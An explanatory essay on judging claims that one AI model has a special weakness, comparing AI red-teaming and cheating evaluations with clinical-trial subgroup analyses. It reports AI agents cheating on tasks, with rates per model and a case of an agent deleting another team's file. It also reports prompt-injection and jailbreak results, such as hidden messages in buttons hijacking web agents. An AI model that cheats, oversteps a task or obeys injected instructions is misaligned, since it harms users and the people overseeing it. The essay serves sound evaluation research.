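# Model-specific vulnerabilities in AI: real differences or artifacts of many comparisons?

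## What a model-specific claim says, and its counterpart in clinical trials

An AI model has a model-specific vulnerability when it fails on some kind of input more often than its general failure rate and other models' results would predict. Evaluators look for such vulnerabilities by running the same attacks (inputs meant to make a model misbehave) or the same tasks on several models and counting the failures. For attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge marks as successful. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. Evaluators' findings often lead to a fix, meaning any change that should make the model fail less, such as further training, a filter or an added instruction.

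If the weakness really belongs to one model, the developer may need to design or tune a fix for that model alone, and will have to maintain it. If other models share the weakness, that work is wasted, and the weakness stays in the other models, where nobody is looking for it. A shared weakness can easily look specific to one model. A team that tests 20 models on 25 tasks has 500 rates to look through, and the most striking of them will look special even if all 20 models share the same weaknesses.

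Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago. After showing that a drug worked on average, they would split their patients by age, sex or medical history and report that it worked in one group but not in another. Most of these "subgroup claims", as statisticians call them, did not hold up, and the practices that medical statisticians developed for judging them carry over surprisingly well to AI models.

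### Four different claims

Someone who reports that a model "is vulnerable to translated requests" may mean any of these:

- Some input makes this model fail.
- This model fails more often than others overall.
- This model is unusually weak to one kind of input.
- This model needs a fix of its own.

A single confirmed failure is enough to show that some input makes a model fail, but this is rarely new information. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that every model the institute tested for this attempted it, and that over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. These rates are lower bounds, because the institute counted cases with an automated monitor that may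 miss some. "GPT-5.4 cheats" is therefore true, but it doesn't distinguish GPT-5.4 from the other models tested.

The other three claims compare models. An invented example with two models and two kinds of input shows how these claims differ. Model A stays the same, while Model B has three versions. The last column gives the failure rate on translated requests after both models receive the same fix.

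| | Role-play requests | Translated requests | Translated requests, after a shared fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Model B, worse overall | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Model B, with a special weakness | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Model B, with a special weakness that the shared fix does not touch | 20% | 80% | 80% |

All three versions of model B fail on 80% of translated requests, twice model A's rate, so an evaluator who tested only translated requests could not tell the three versions apart. The version that is worse overall also fails 40 points more often than model A on role-play requests. Translation adds 20 points to both models' failure rates, so this version's weakness is not specific to translation. This is a level difference, meaning that one model fails more than another across all kinds of input.

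Where model B has a special weakness, its rate matches model A's on role-play, but translation adds 60 points to it, compared with 20 for model A. This difference between differences is an interaction, but it doesn't show that model B needs its own fix. In the third row, the shared fix lowers both models' rates by 20 points. Model B may need more of the same fix, or a stronger one, but the table gives no reason to design a different one. The fix affects the two models differently only in the last row, which shows a second interaction, between fix and model. Evaluators who design a separate fix as soon as they find a special weakness have not checked for this second interaction.

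Real results sometimes show these patterns. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models both with single messages and over several turns of conversation. Going from one turn to several raised the attack success rate by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lowered it for all three Amazon Nova models. Models that differed only in their overall level of vulnerability could not move in opposite directions like this.

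*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment on fixes for cheating. The security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt, with and without instructions not to cheat. The sternest instruction cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but cheating rose in four models. If those increases were not due to chance, they would suggest that the four models need a different fix. However, the 1,518 runs include only 23 for each model and prompt version, so one extra cheated run raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points. An increase of one or two runs in a few of the 22 models would not be surprising.

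### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

The largest published gaps between models are mostly level differences, or at least nobody has shown them to be more. One example comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one run, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

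GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the highest rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between rates of 0.8% and 62.8%. Faisal gives a confidence interval only for Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1% and an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Confidence intervals are usually calculated at the 95% level, meaning that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval as wide as Faisal's hardly matters for a gap of 62 percentage points, but it makes it hard to rank Claude Opus 5.5 against Gemini 4 Neon, whose rate of 8.0% is also uncertain.

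So Gemini 3.8 Flash really does cheat far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. But its 62.8% rate is only one column of the invented table, so it doesn't show whether the model has a special weakness. The model could do badly on every safety test, or it could be ordinary everywhere else. To find out which, an evaluator has to compare the rate with the same model's rates on other kinds of input, and compare both with the other models' rates. The average over 25 scenarios can also hide a more specific weakness, because a model that always cheats in 15 scenarios and never in the other ten gets the same score as one that cheats in 60% of runs in every scenario.

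Gray Swan also measured how often a single attempt gets some models to help with chemical or biological weapons. Gemini 4 Neon did worse than GPT-6.2 Astra on both, at 5.7% against 1.4% for chemical requests and 6.2% against 2.9% for biological ones. This looks mainly like a level difference, meaning that Neon is more vulnerable than Astra in general. There may also be an interaction, meaning an extra weakness specific to cheating, because Neon's rate there is ten times Astra's, compared with two to four times for weapons. But we can't tell by eye from three pairs of small percentages.

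The models rank differently on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, according to the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网, *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, 2026). On cheating, the Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A reversal like this is better evidence of an interaction than a single gap of any size.

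### The model as a subgroup

In a drug trial, investigators give the drug to some patients and a placebo to others and compare how many die. In a test of AI models, the attack, or the fix, corresponds to the drug, the plain request without the attack to the placebo, each run to a patient, a failure to a death, and the model to the subgroup. Old patients die more often than young ones whether or not they take the drug. This is a level difference, and it doesn't show that the drug fails in the old. The subgroup claim is that the drug changes the death rate by a different amount in old patients than in young ones.

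Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw part of the same parallel in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They imagine a new attack that succeeds 65% of the time when an older one succeeds 40% of the time, and a trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. These numbers describe only the attacks or patients in the study. Calling the new attack or treatment better is a claim about untested attacks or patients, so it needs more support than the fact that 65 is larger than 40.

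The standard warning about subgroups comes from a heart-attack trial. Between March 1985 and December 1987, 417 hospitals enrolled 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Half of them, chosen at random, took aspirin for a month, and the other half took a placebo. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 804 of 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4%) died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) on the placebo. The p value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if aspirin had no effect, was below 0.00001.

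The group gave its results as changes in odds, the number who die divided by the number who do not. In its own example, a fall from 10% dead to 8% takes the odds from 10/90 to 8/92, a reduction of 22%. Log-odds are the logarithm of that quantity; here they go from −2.20 to −2.44. Statisticians like the scale because percentages get cramped near 0 and 100. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 50% to 67%, though one covers a single percentage point and the other 17. (The rates in the invented table give the same verdicts in points and in log-odds. Real rates often will not.)

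Aspirin cut the odds of death by 23% (95% confidence interval 15% to 30%). According to SHEU's *Astrology aspirin and your heart*, the journal's editors or reviewers asked for a breakdown by kind of patient. Peto, one of the investigators, objected in principle to dredging the data this way. The team agreed to the request but first divided the patients by star sign. For those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9%, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance error) of 13 points. For everyone else, it lowered the odds by 28%, with a standard deviation of 5 points and a p value below 0.00001.

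The two effects lie 37 points apart, and the combined standard deviation of that gap is about 14, so a formal interaction test that treated this one contrast as planned in advance would have found the difference significant. The problem is therefore more serious than in the common retelling, where people read too much into a small group because one result was significant and the other was not. The reason to doubt the difference is how the signs were chosen. If birth signs have no influence and someone sorts the twelve results and compares the worst two with the other ten, the gap will average about two standard deviations, and the observed gap was a little under three.

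The ISIS-2 group also found that aspirin seemed to do nothing for diabetics or for patients who had already had a heart attack. These subgroups differed from the rest about as much as the astrological ones did, but a doctor could think up a mechanism for either. The group considered the result for earlier heart attacks implausible, since aspirin clearly reduced further attacks in hospital among those same patients (38 of 1,454 with aspirin, 66 of 1,483 without). It advised that, when there is little evidence that the effect really varies between subgroups, the overall result should count for more in judging a subgroup than the subgroup's own data.

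The advice only partly fits AI models. Star signs can't affect how a drug works, but developers train models differently, which is a real reason to expect some differences. The ISIS-2 group likewise thought that the size of an effect may well vary between biological subgroups, though its direction usually stays the same. A sensible starting guess is therefore that a shared fix probably helps every model somewhat, and a test that shows no visible benefit for one model is weak evidence that the fix can't help it.

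### Where the parallel is imperfect

A test on a model costs little to repeat, so an evaluator can run the same model with and without the attack as often as the budget allows. Gray Swan has gathered 8.5 million attack conversations with 147 models since September 2024. The aspirin trial took nearly three years, and researchers could not repeat the same heart attack in the same patients with the other tablet. Evaluators therefore mostly lack the excuse that trialists had for publishing a surprising subgroup result without checking it again.

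However, a trial draws thousands of separate patients into a subgroup, while 20 models come from a handful of developers, and models from one developer tend to resemble one another. Faisal noted that the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Twenty models therefore provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would about what is normal and what stands out. Models from the same developer can still differ, though. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%.

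For security, the most important difference from clinical trials is that attackers look for the worst case. A doctor choosing a drug wants to know its average effect on similar patients. An attacker tries many inputs and reuses the one that works, so a model with a low average failure rate can still be easy to break. The research organisation FAR.AI therefore ranks models by how much money it takes to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks.

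A single easy, reliable attack is reason enough to fix a model, whatever the model's average result and however many comparisons the evaluators made. But it is not evidence that other models lack the same vulnerability. Such evidence requires searching those models just as hard, as FAR.AI did by testing all four under identical conditions.

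## How subgroup claims in clinical trials have fared

The birth-sign result in the ISIS-2 aspirin trial was a deliberate demonstration. Several groups of researchers have examined subgroup claims made in earnest, reading large samples of trial reports and checking each claim against a list of standards. One group also looked for later trials that had retested the claims.

### Surveys of published claims

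Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012), in *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, sampled trials published in 2007 in 118 core clinical journals. Of the 469 trials they included, 207 reported subgroup analyses, and 64 of these claimed a subgroup difference on the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Trained reviewers checked the most strongly worded claim from each of the 64 trials against ten criteria. Some criteria concern planning, such as whether the investigators named the subgroup in advance and tested no more than five subgroups. Others cover whether an interaction test was significant or whether other studies had similar results.

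Of the 64 claims, 54 met four or fewer of the criteria. Sixty used a characteristic that patients had before treatment, such as age, but each of the other criteria was met by fewer than half of the claims. The investigators had clearly planned the analysis in 26 cases and correctly predicted the direction of the difference in four. Only six claims had a significant interaction test. These included just two of the 20 most strongly worded claims, so confident wording was a poor guide to whether a claim had this support.

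One of the trials compared two ways of immobilising a dislocated shoulder. With the arm turned outwards, 26% of patients had a recurrence, compared with 42% with it turned inwards. The benefit was significant only in patients aged 21 to 30, so the investigators concluded that the method worked better at those ages. But every age group is smaller than the whole trial, so a benefit that is identical at all ages can easily reach significance in one group and miss it in the others. Sun and colleagues found that the claim failed eight of the ten criteria. An evaluator makes the same mistake by concluding that a fix works only on model A because the improvement was significant there and not on model B.

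The survey measures how well investigators supported their claims in print, and a poorly supported claim can still be true. Half of the 64 trials reported running an interaction test, but only 20 of those 32 gave the p value or enough numbers to calculate it. Some of the rest might have passed if they had reported more. Sun and colleagues also concede that no compelling empirical evidence supports their criteria, which rest mainly on logic and agreement among methodologists.

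Wallach and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, also looked for later tests of the claims. They found 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of 64 trials. Some of these trials came from Sun's project, so the two surveys are not independent. For 46 of the claims (39%), the trial's own data gave a significant interaction test. This is a much larger share than Sun's six in 64, but Sun and colleagues took one claim per trial, always about the primary outcome, while Wallach and colleagues took every claim in the abstract. Of the 46 supported claims, the investigators had planned only 13 in advance and had adjusted only one for the number of tests they ran.

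Wallach and colleagues then searched the articles that cited these trials, up to July 2016. Other researchers had tried to corroborate five of the 46 findings, either in a new trial or in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. None of the five attempts found a significant subgroup difference, and every meta-analysis found a smaller difference than the original trial.

All five retested findings failed, but that is weak evidence about the 41 that nobody retested. Even if 45% of such findings would pass a retest, all five would fail about one time in 20. The retests may also have been too small to detect real differences. If all five differences were real and each retest had a 30% chance of detecting its difference, all five retests would still miss 17% of the time.

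Chances that low are plausible. Van Zwet, Greenland, Imbens and colleagues, quoted in *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), examined the main results of 23,551 trials. They estimated that most had far less power (the chance of detecting the real effect) than the 80% or 90% that trialists usually aim for. As a result, significant findings tend to exaggerate the effect, and attempts to repeat them often miss significance even when the effect is real. Subgroup differences are even harder to detect than overall effects. Wallach's survey is therefore good evidence that most claims lacked support in their own data and that hardly anyone checked the others, but weak evidence about how many claims were false.

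A more recent survey suggests that practice has not improved much, at least in cancer research. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, examined 379 large cancer trials published between 2004 and 2020. The trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects, and only one trial corrected for the number of tests. Investigators in 55 trials claimed 101 differences between subgroups, and 29 of those trials reported no interaction test. Sherry and colleagues rated the credibility of each claim with a standard instrument called ICEMAN. They rated 94 claims as low or very low, seven as moderate and none as high.

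They also found that trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than successful trials. Claims of subgroup differences from these failed trials were also more likely to lack an interaction test. This isn't surprising, because a drug that fails overall can still look useful if it seems to work in some group of patients. A team whose new attack has little effect on average has a similar incentive to look for one model on which it works well.

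The results are similar in a smaller field, the treatment of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* (2022) counted 11 trials that claimed a subgroup difference, three of which reported an interaction test. But most aspects of method had improved since 2000, and nine of the 13 claims in those trials were worded only as suggestions.

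### Amlodipine, a planned subgroup that failed

A well-planned subgroup analysis can still mislead. The PRAISE trial, reported in *Effect of amlodipine on morbidity and mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (1996), compared amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure and chest pain, with a placebo in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. The investigators divided patients into those whose heart failure came from narrowed coronary arteries (ischaemic) and those with other causes (non-ischaemic). They then randomised within each group so that each would be split about evenly between amlodipine and placebo.

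Amlodipine made little difference overall. Among patients on the drug, 39% died or were hospitalised with a major cardiovascular problem, compared with 42% on the placebo (p = 0.31). Amlodipine made no difference in ischaemic patients, but it cut the risk of death by 46% in non-ischaemic patients (p < 0.001).

This claim was unusually good by the standards of Sun's survey. The investigators had defined the subgroup in advance by a pre-treatment characteristic and had randomised patients within it. They wrote only that the possible benefit required further study.

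They then did that study, PRAISE-2, which enrolled 1,654 patients with non-ischaemic heart failure (Packer, Carson, Elkayam and colleagues, 2013, *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients*). There were 278 deaths on amlodipine and 262 on the placebo. The hazard ratio, which is the risk of dying at any given time on the drug divided by the risk on the placebo, was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.29). When the investigators pooled the non-ischaemic patients from both trials, the ratio was 0.97.

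The retest was large enough to rule out a benefit anywhere near 46% for patients like these, because its interval excludes any reduction in risk of more than 8%. The first result failed to replicate despite its very small p value. Sherry and colleagues counted 4,148 tests in cancer trials alone. If none of the tested effects existed, about four of those tests would still give p values below 0.001 by chance, and researchers would be most likely to notice and follow up those four.

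Packer had presented the main result of the failed retest by 2000, when Relias Media's *CHF drug trials are highlight of ACC 2000* covered it, but the full paper came out 13 years later. Until then, anyone who searched journals for full reports of retests, as Wallach and colleagues later did for other claims, could easily have missed this one.

### Ticagrelor, a dispute that nobody has settled

The PLATO trial compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and the older clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with heart attacks or related emergencies in 43 countries. After a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11.7% on clopidogrel. But *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024) recounts that in the United States, patients on ticagrelor had a 27% higher risk than those on clopidogrel. The US Food and Drug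 Administration (FDA) turned down the first application from ticagrelor's manufacturer, AstraZeneca.

Mahaffey, Wojdyla, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region*, reported a significant interaction between treatment and region in the PLATO trial (p = 0.045). One of the two explanations they considered was chance, because they had run many subgroup analyses. They also calculated a 32% probability that at least one of the four planned regions would numerically favour clopidogrel.

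The p value of 0.045 overstates how surprising the American result is, because it ignores the other subgroup tests. The 32% figure understates it, because it counts reversals of any size in a region, and the American excess was 27%.

The other explanation was the daily dose of aspirin, the only one of 37 factors the investigators examined that explained much of the difference. In the United States, 53.6% of patients took a median dose of at least 300 mg a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Among patients on low doses of aspirin, ticagrelor was associated with better outcomes than clopidogrel.

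This analysis can't show that high doses of aspirin interfere with ticagrelor, though they might. The investigators picked aspirin out of 37 candidates after seeing the result. Because high doses were almost unique to the United States, anything else unusual about American patients or hospitals could produce much the same pattern. Doctors also chose the doses and could change them during the trial, so patients on high doses may have differed from the others in ways that affected their outcomes. This is why one of Sun's criteria is that the characteristic be measured before treatment.

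A new trial in American patients could have tested whether the result was real. The FDA's outside advisers voted seven to one for approval but urged the agency to require such a trial afterwards. The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011, and a senior official reasoned that the drug deserved approval whether chance or aspirin explained the American result. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, had recommended against approval and considered the American data the more trustworthy part of PLATO.

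Marciniak's view suggests a third explanation, that the errors lay outside the United States. AstraZeneca monitored most of the trial's sites, but only outside staff monitored those in Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States. Ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel in all four countries. Aspirin can hardly explain the results in the three countries other than the United States, where few patients can have taken high doses. But the critics picked out this pattern after seeing the data, as happened with the aspirin explanation, so it deserves the same suspicion.

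PLATO's leaders replied that a statistical analysis gave no reason to suspect that monitoring had influenced the results. Doshi found that this analysis had not directly compared outcomes at the two kinds of site, and that its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician. Carroll said that such a comparison made no sense. Doshi also found discrepancies in the trial's records of deaths. The US Justice Department had closed an investigation of PLATO in 2014, and told Doshi that the allegations lacked sufficient merit.

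Later trials have mostly failed to reproduce ticagrelor's overall advantage. In one, with mostly Japanese patients, 9.0% of those on ticagrelor had a heart attack, stroke or vascular death, compared with 6.3% on clopidogrel. Eric Bates, a co-author of the US treatment guidelines, thinks that PLATO was sound and that better care has since left fewer events for the drug to prevent. If he is wrong, the American patients in PLATO were not an exception. The usual advice is to trust the overall result over a surprising subgroup, but this advice works only if the overall result is reliable. Similarly, if a judge in an AI evaluation scored 19 models incorrectly and one correctly, the correctly scored model would look like the outlier.

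### Cetuximab and KRAS, a claim that held

Some subgroup claims hold up, and the best known concerns bowel cancer. Cetuximab is an antibody that blocks a receptor on the surface of tumour cells. When active, the receptor makes the cell grow through a chain of signals that includes a protein called KRAS. In some tumours, a mutation leaves KRAS permanently switched on. Blocking the receptor should have no effect in these tumours, because the signal starts further down the chain.

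Karapetis and colleagues (2008), in *K-ras Mutations and Benefit from Cetuximab in Advanced Colorectal Cancer*, tested this with stored tumour samples from 394 of the 572 patients in an earlier trial. About 42% of the tumours had the mutation. Among patients without the mutation, median survival was 9.5 months with cetuximab and 4.8 months without. Among patients with it, median survival was 4.5 months with cetuximab and 4.6 months without. The interaction test for survival gave a p value of 0.01.

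Earlier that year, *Wild-Type KRAS Is Required for Panitumumab Efficacy in Patients With Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Amado et al., 2008) had reported the same pattern for panitumumab, another antibody against the same receptor. The hazard ratio for death or growth of the cancer was 0.45 in patients without the mutation and 0.99 in those with it. In 2009 the FDA changed the labels of both drugs to advise against using them on tumours with these mutations.

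| | Amlodipine in non-ischaemic patients | Ticagrelor in the United States | Cetuximab without a KRAS mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the subgroup part of the trial's original plan? | Yes | Region yes, aspirin dose no | No |
| Evidence behind the claim | 46% lower risk of death, p < 0.001 | Interaction by region, p = 0.045 | Interaction for survival, p = 0.01 |
| Did the explanation come before the result? | No specific one | No | Yes |
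| Did another trial test the claim? | Yes, and it found no benefit | Not before the FDA approved the drug | Yes, a trial of a similar drug found the same pattern |

The KRAS claim held up and the amlodipine claim did not, even though PRAISE was better planned and the p value for amlodipine was smaller. Both apparent effects were large. In the KRAS comparison, survival roughly doubled in one group and did not change in the other.

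The mechanism is a better explanation. Biologists already knew how the receptor and KRAS were connected, so they could predict both which patients would be the exceptions and that their benefit would be close to zero. Making that prediction is much harder than finding a plausible story afterwards, as the PLATO investigators did with aspirin and as any doctor could have done for the diabetics in ISIS-2. The counterpart in an AI evaluation would be a known gap in one model's training or filters that lets the evaluator predict, before testing, which attacks will get through.

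Repetition matters even more. The panitumumab and cetuximab trials involved different patients and drugs, and their results could easily have contradicted each other. With only one of the two trials, the KRAS claim would have been one of medicine's many retrospective findings with a good explanation.

### What blanket doubt can miss

Across all patients in the cetuximab trial, median survival rose from 4.6 to 6.1 months. A doctor who relied on that average and ignored every subgroup claim would have given a toxic drug to the roughly two in five patients it could not help, and would have underestimated its benefit for the rest.

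*GRADE equity guidelines 3*, which advises people who write medical guidelines, warns that average effects can hide differences between groups and that many trials never check whether a treatment works differently for disadvantaged people. But it also says that relative effects are usually similar across populations and that spurious subgroup effects are common. It therefore recommends looking for differences and then judging how credible each one is.

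*Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* (2025) re-examined a trial of inhaled treprostinil, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, and concluded that the trial investigators' subgroup claims lacked credibility. It also found that a different group, patients whose lung vessels had relatively low resistance to blood flow, seemed not to benefit. The paper rated this finding as moderately credible and called for larger studies before anyone acted on it.

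Part of the disagreement comes from treating subgroup differences as either real or not. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* criticises sorting research findings this way, and argues that low replication rates do not imply that most of science is wrong. A subgroup difference may exist but be far smaller than claimed. PRAISE-2 ruled out a large benefit from amlodipine in non-ischaemic patients, but it could not rule out a reduction in risk of a few per cent.

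Reasonable doubt about a reported difference also depends on what share of the differences researchers test are real. Suppose they test 1,000 possible differences, of which 100 are real, with tests that detect 30% of real differences and wrongly flag 5% of the others. They will get 30 true findings and 45 false ones, so 40% of their findings will be true. If 500 of the differences are real, the same tests will give 150 true findings and 25 false ones, so 86% will be true.

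Nobody can tell from these surveys what share of subgroup claims in medicine hold up, because Wallach and colleagues found so few retests. But doctors also have to consider how much harm a mistake would do. Sun and colleagues describe a trial that found no overall difference between two ways of inserting a metal nail into a broken shin bone. A subgroup analysis that met most of their criteria suggested that one method was better for closed fractures and the other for open ones. A surgeon could safely follow that suggestion, because neither method would harm the patient if the suggestion was wrong. By contrast, withholding aspirin from someone with a heart attack because of a chance result could harm them.

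Real differences could be more common among AI models than among groups of patients, or they could be rare for many kinds of attack, if differently trained models end up with the same weaknesses. We can't learn which is true from clinical trials, so we have to decide how much to doubt a model-specific claim at the outset from evidence about the models themselves.

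## How far AI models share their weaknesses

When one model fails on an input, an evaluator needs a rough idea of how likely other models are to fail on it too. The most direct way to find out is to try attacks that worked on one model against others. Researchers have done this on a large scale for prompt injection.

### A competition with 13 models

Gray Swan hosted a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. The results appeared in March 2026. Participants hid their instructions in emails, documents or code. In the 41 scenarios, agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply satisfied an AI judge, usually by giving the user no sign of the attack. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded.

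The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze a large red-teaming competition. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke every model, but some far more often than others. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how often attacks on it succeeded. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science exam was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models (p = 0.3).

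The seventeenfold gap in rates is weaker evidence than it looks that Gemini 2.5 Pro has weaknesses Opus lacks, because participants chose which models to attack and what to try on them. The organisers warned that this uneven effort makes the rates a poor measure of security in real use.

### The same attacks on every model

The organisers then picked 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others. (Models that can't read images got 2,449.) Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to break, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. The easiest were Qwen3 VL 235B, a model with downloadable weights, at 53%, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, at 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but in the rerun its rate was 45%, lower than either of theirs. So at least part of its unusually poor result in the competition came from which attacks people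 had tried on it.

In the rerun, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, 25% to 64% worked on the weaker models, but only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

A rate of 44% is substantial, given that many of these attacks don't work reliably even on the model they first broke. When the organisers reran attacks on their original Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again, but many failed. Attacks that had broken Opus were therefore about as reliable on some other models as they could be expected to be on Opus.

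Some attacks were close to universal. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI suggests such attacks may exploit general weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

The rerun may well overstate how much models share weaknesses, mainly because participants could carry attacks from one model to another. Someone whose attack had worked on three weak models would naturally try it on Opus next, so the attacks that broke Opus may include many that had already worked on other models. The organisers acknowledge that this could inflate the transfer rates. The 50 most active participants also accounted for about 88% of the activity, so many attacks probably resemble one another.

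The sample is also small, at 44 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent, a rate of 44% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 59%. They come from at most 13 scenarios, presumably ones in which most agents are easy to hijack. Still, if the models' weaknesses were mostly unrelated, only a very large bias would produce rates of 44% or more on every other model.

### Why a shared weakness can look specific

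Suppose every attack has a certain strength and every model a certain resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Three attacks on three invented models would then give these results:

| | Model A, most resistant | Model B | Model C, least resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | fails | fails | works |
| Medium attack | fails | works | works |
| Strong attack | works | works | works |

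Everything that breaks model A also breaks model B, and everything that breaks model B also breaks model C.

An evaluator who tried only the weak attack would find that it breaks model C and neither of the others. Model C is less resistant to everything, so this result reflects a difference in overall resistance, even though it looks like a model-specific vulnerability. Evidence of a special weakness would be a result that doesn't follow the models' order of overall resistance, such as an attack that breaks model A or B but not model C.

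Real attacks work only some of the time, so the nesting is never perfect. A simple way to allow for this is to set the log-odds of success equal to the attack's strength minus the model's resistance. If one model has a resistance of 0 and another has a resistance of 3, an attack of strength −1 works 27% of the time on the first model and 2% of the time on the second. An attack of strength 2 works 88% and 27% of the time. The gap in log-odds is 3 for both attacks, because the models differ only in overall resistance. But the gap in success rates grows from 25 percentage points to 61, which could make the first model look especially weak to the second attack.

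### How well real results fit the pattern

The TRAP benchmark gives a cleaner test because every model faced the same attacks and no participants chose targets. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents everyday tasks on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon. They combined 18 tasks with 35 hidden messages to make 630 attacks, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link.

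GPT-5 was the hardest of the six models to break. Of the 80 attacks that worked on it, an average of 82.5% also worked on each of the other five models.

| Model | Success rate of all 630 attacks | Success rate of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 89% |

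An attack that broke GPT-5 was more than four times as likely as the average attack to break Claude Sonnet 3.7, and about twice as likely to break DeepSeek-R1. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, the two columns would be about the same.

Korgul and colleagues also emphasise that attacks carry over much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way. Of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5, 71 (89%) also broke DeepSeek-R1, but those 71 were only 26% of the 273 attacks that broke DeepSeek-R1. This asymmetry is not separate evidence for nesting, because any two models broken by different numbers of attacks will show it, even if their weaknesses are unrelated. The useful comparison is the one in the table, between the attacks that broke GPT-5 and attacks in general.

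The nesting is also far from complete. Between 8 and 21 of GPT-5's 80 attacks failed on each of the other models. Some of these exceptions may be chance, because the researchers ran the full set only once. Llama 4 Maverick had the most exceptions, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, so it may have escaped some attacks because it was bad at using websites rather than because it resisted them.

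What the models share may also be a weakness to the setting more than to the message. Of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5, 77 used a button and three used a link. The researchers compared the two directly on the copy of Gmail, with 35 matched pairs of attacks:

| Model | Success with a link | Success with a button |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 66% |

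Swapping the link for a button multiplied the odds of success by between 13 and 20 in all three models. An evaluator who had tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash could have correctly reported a large weakness to buttons, but the other two models have much the same weakness.

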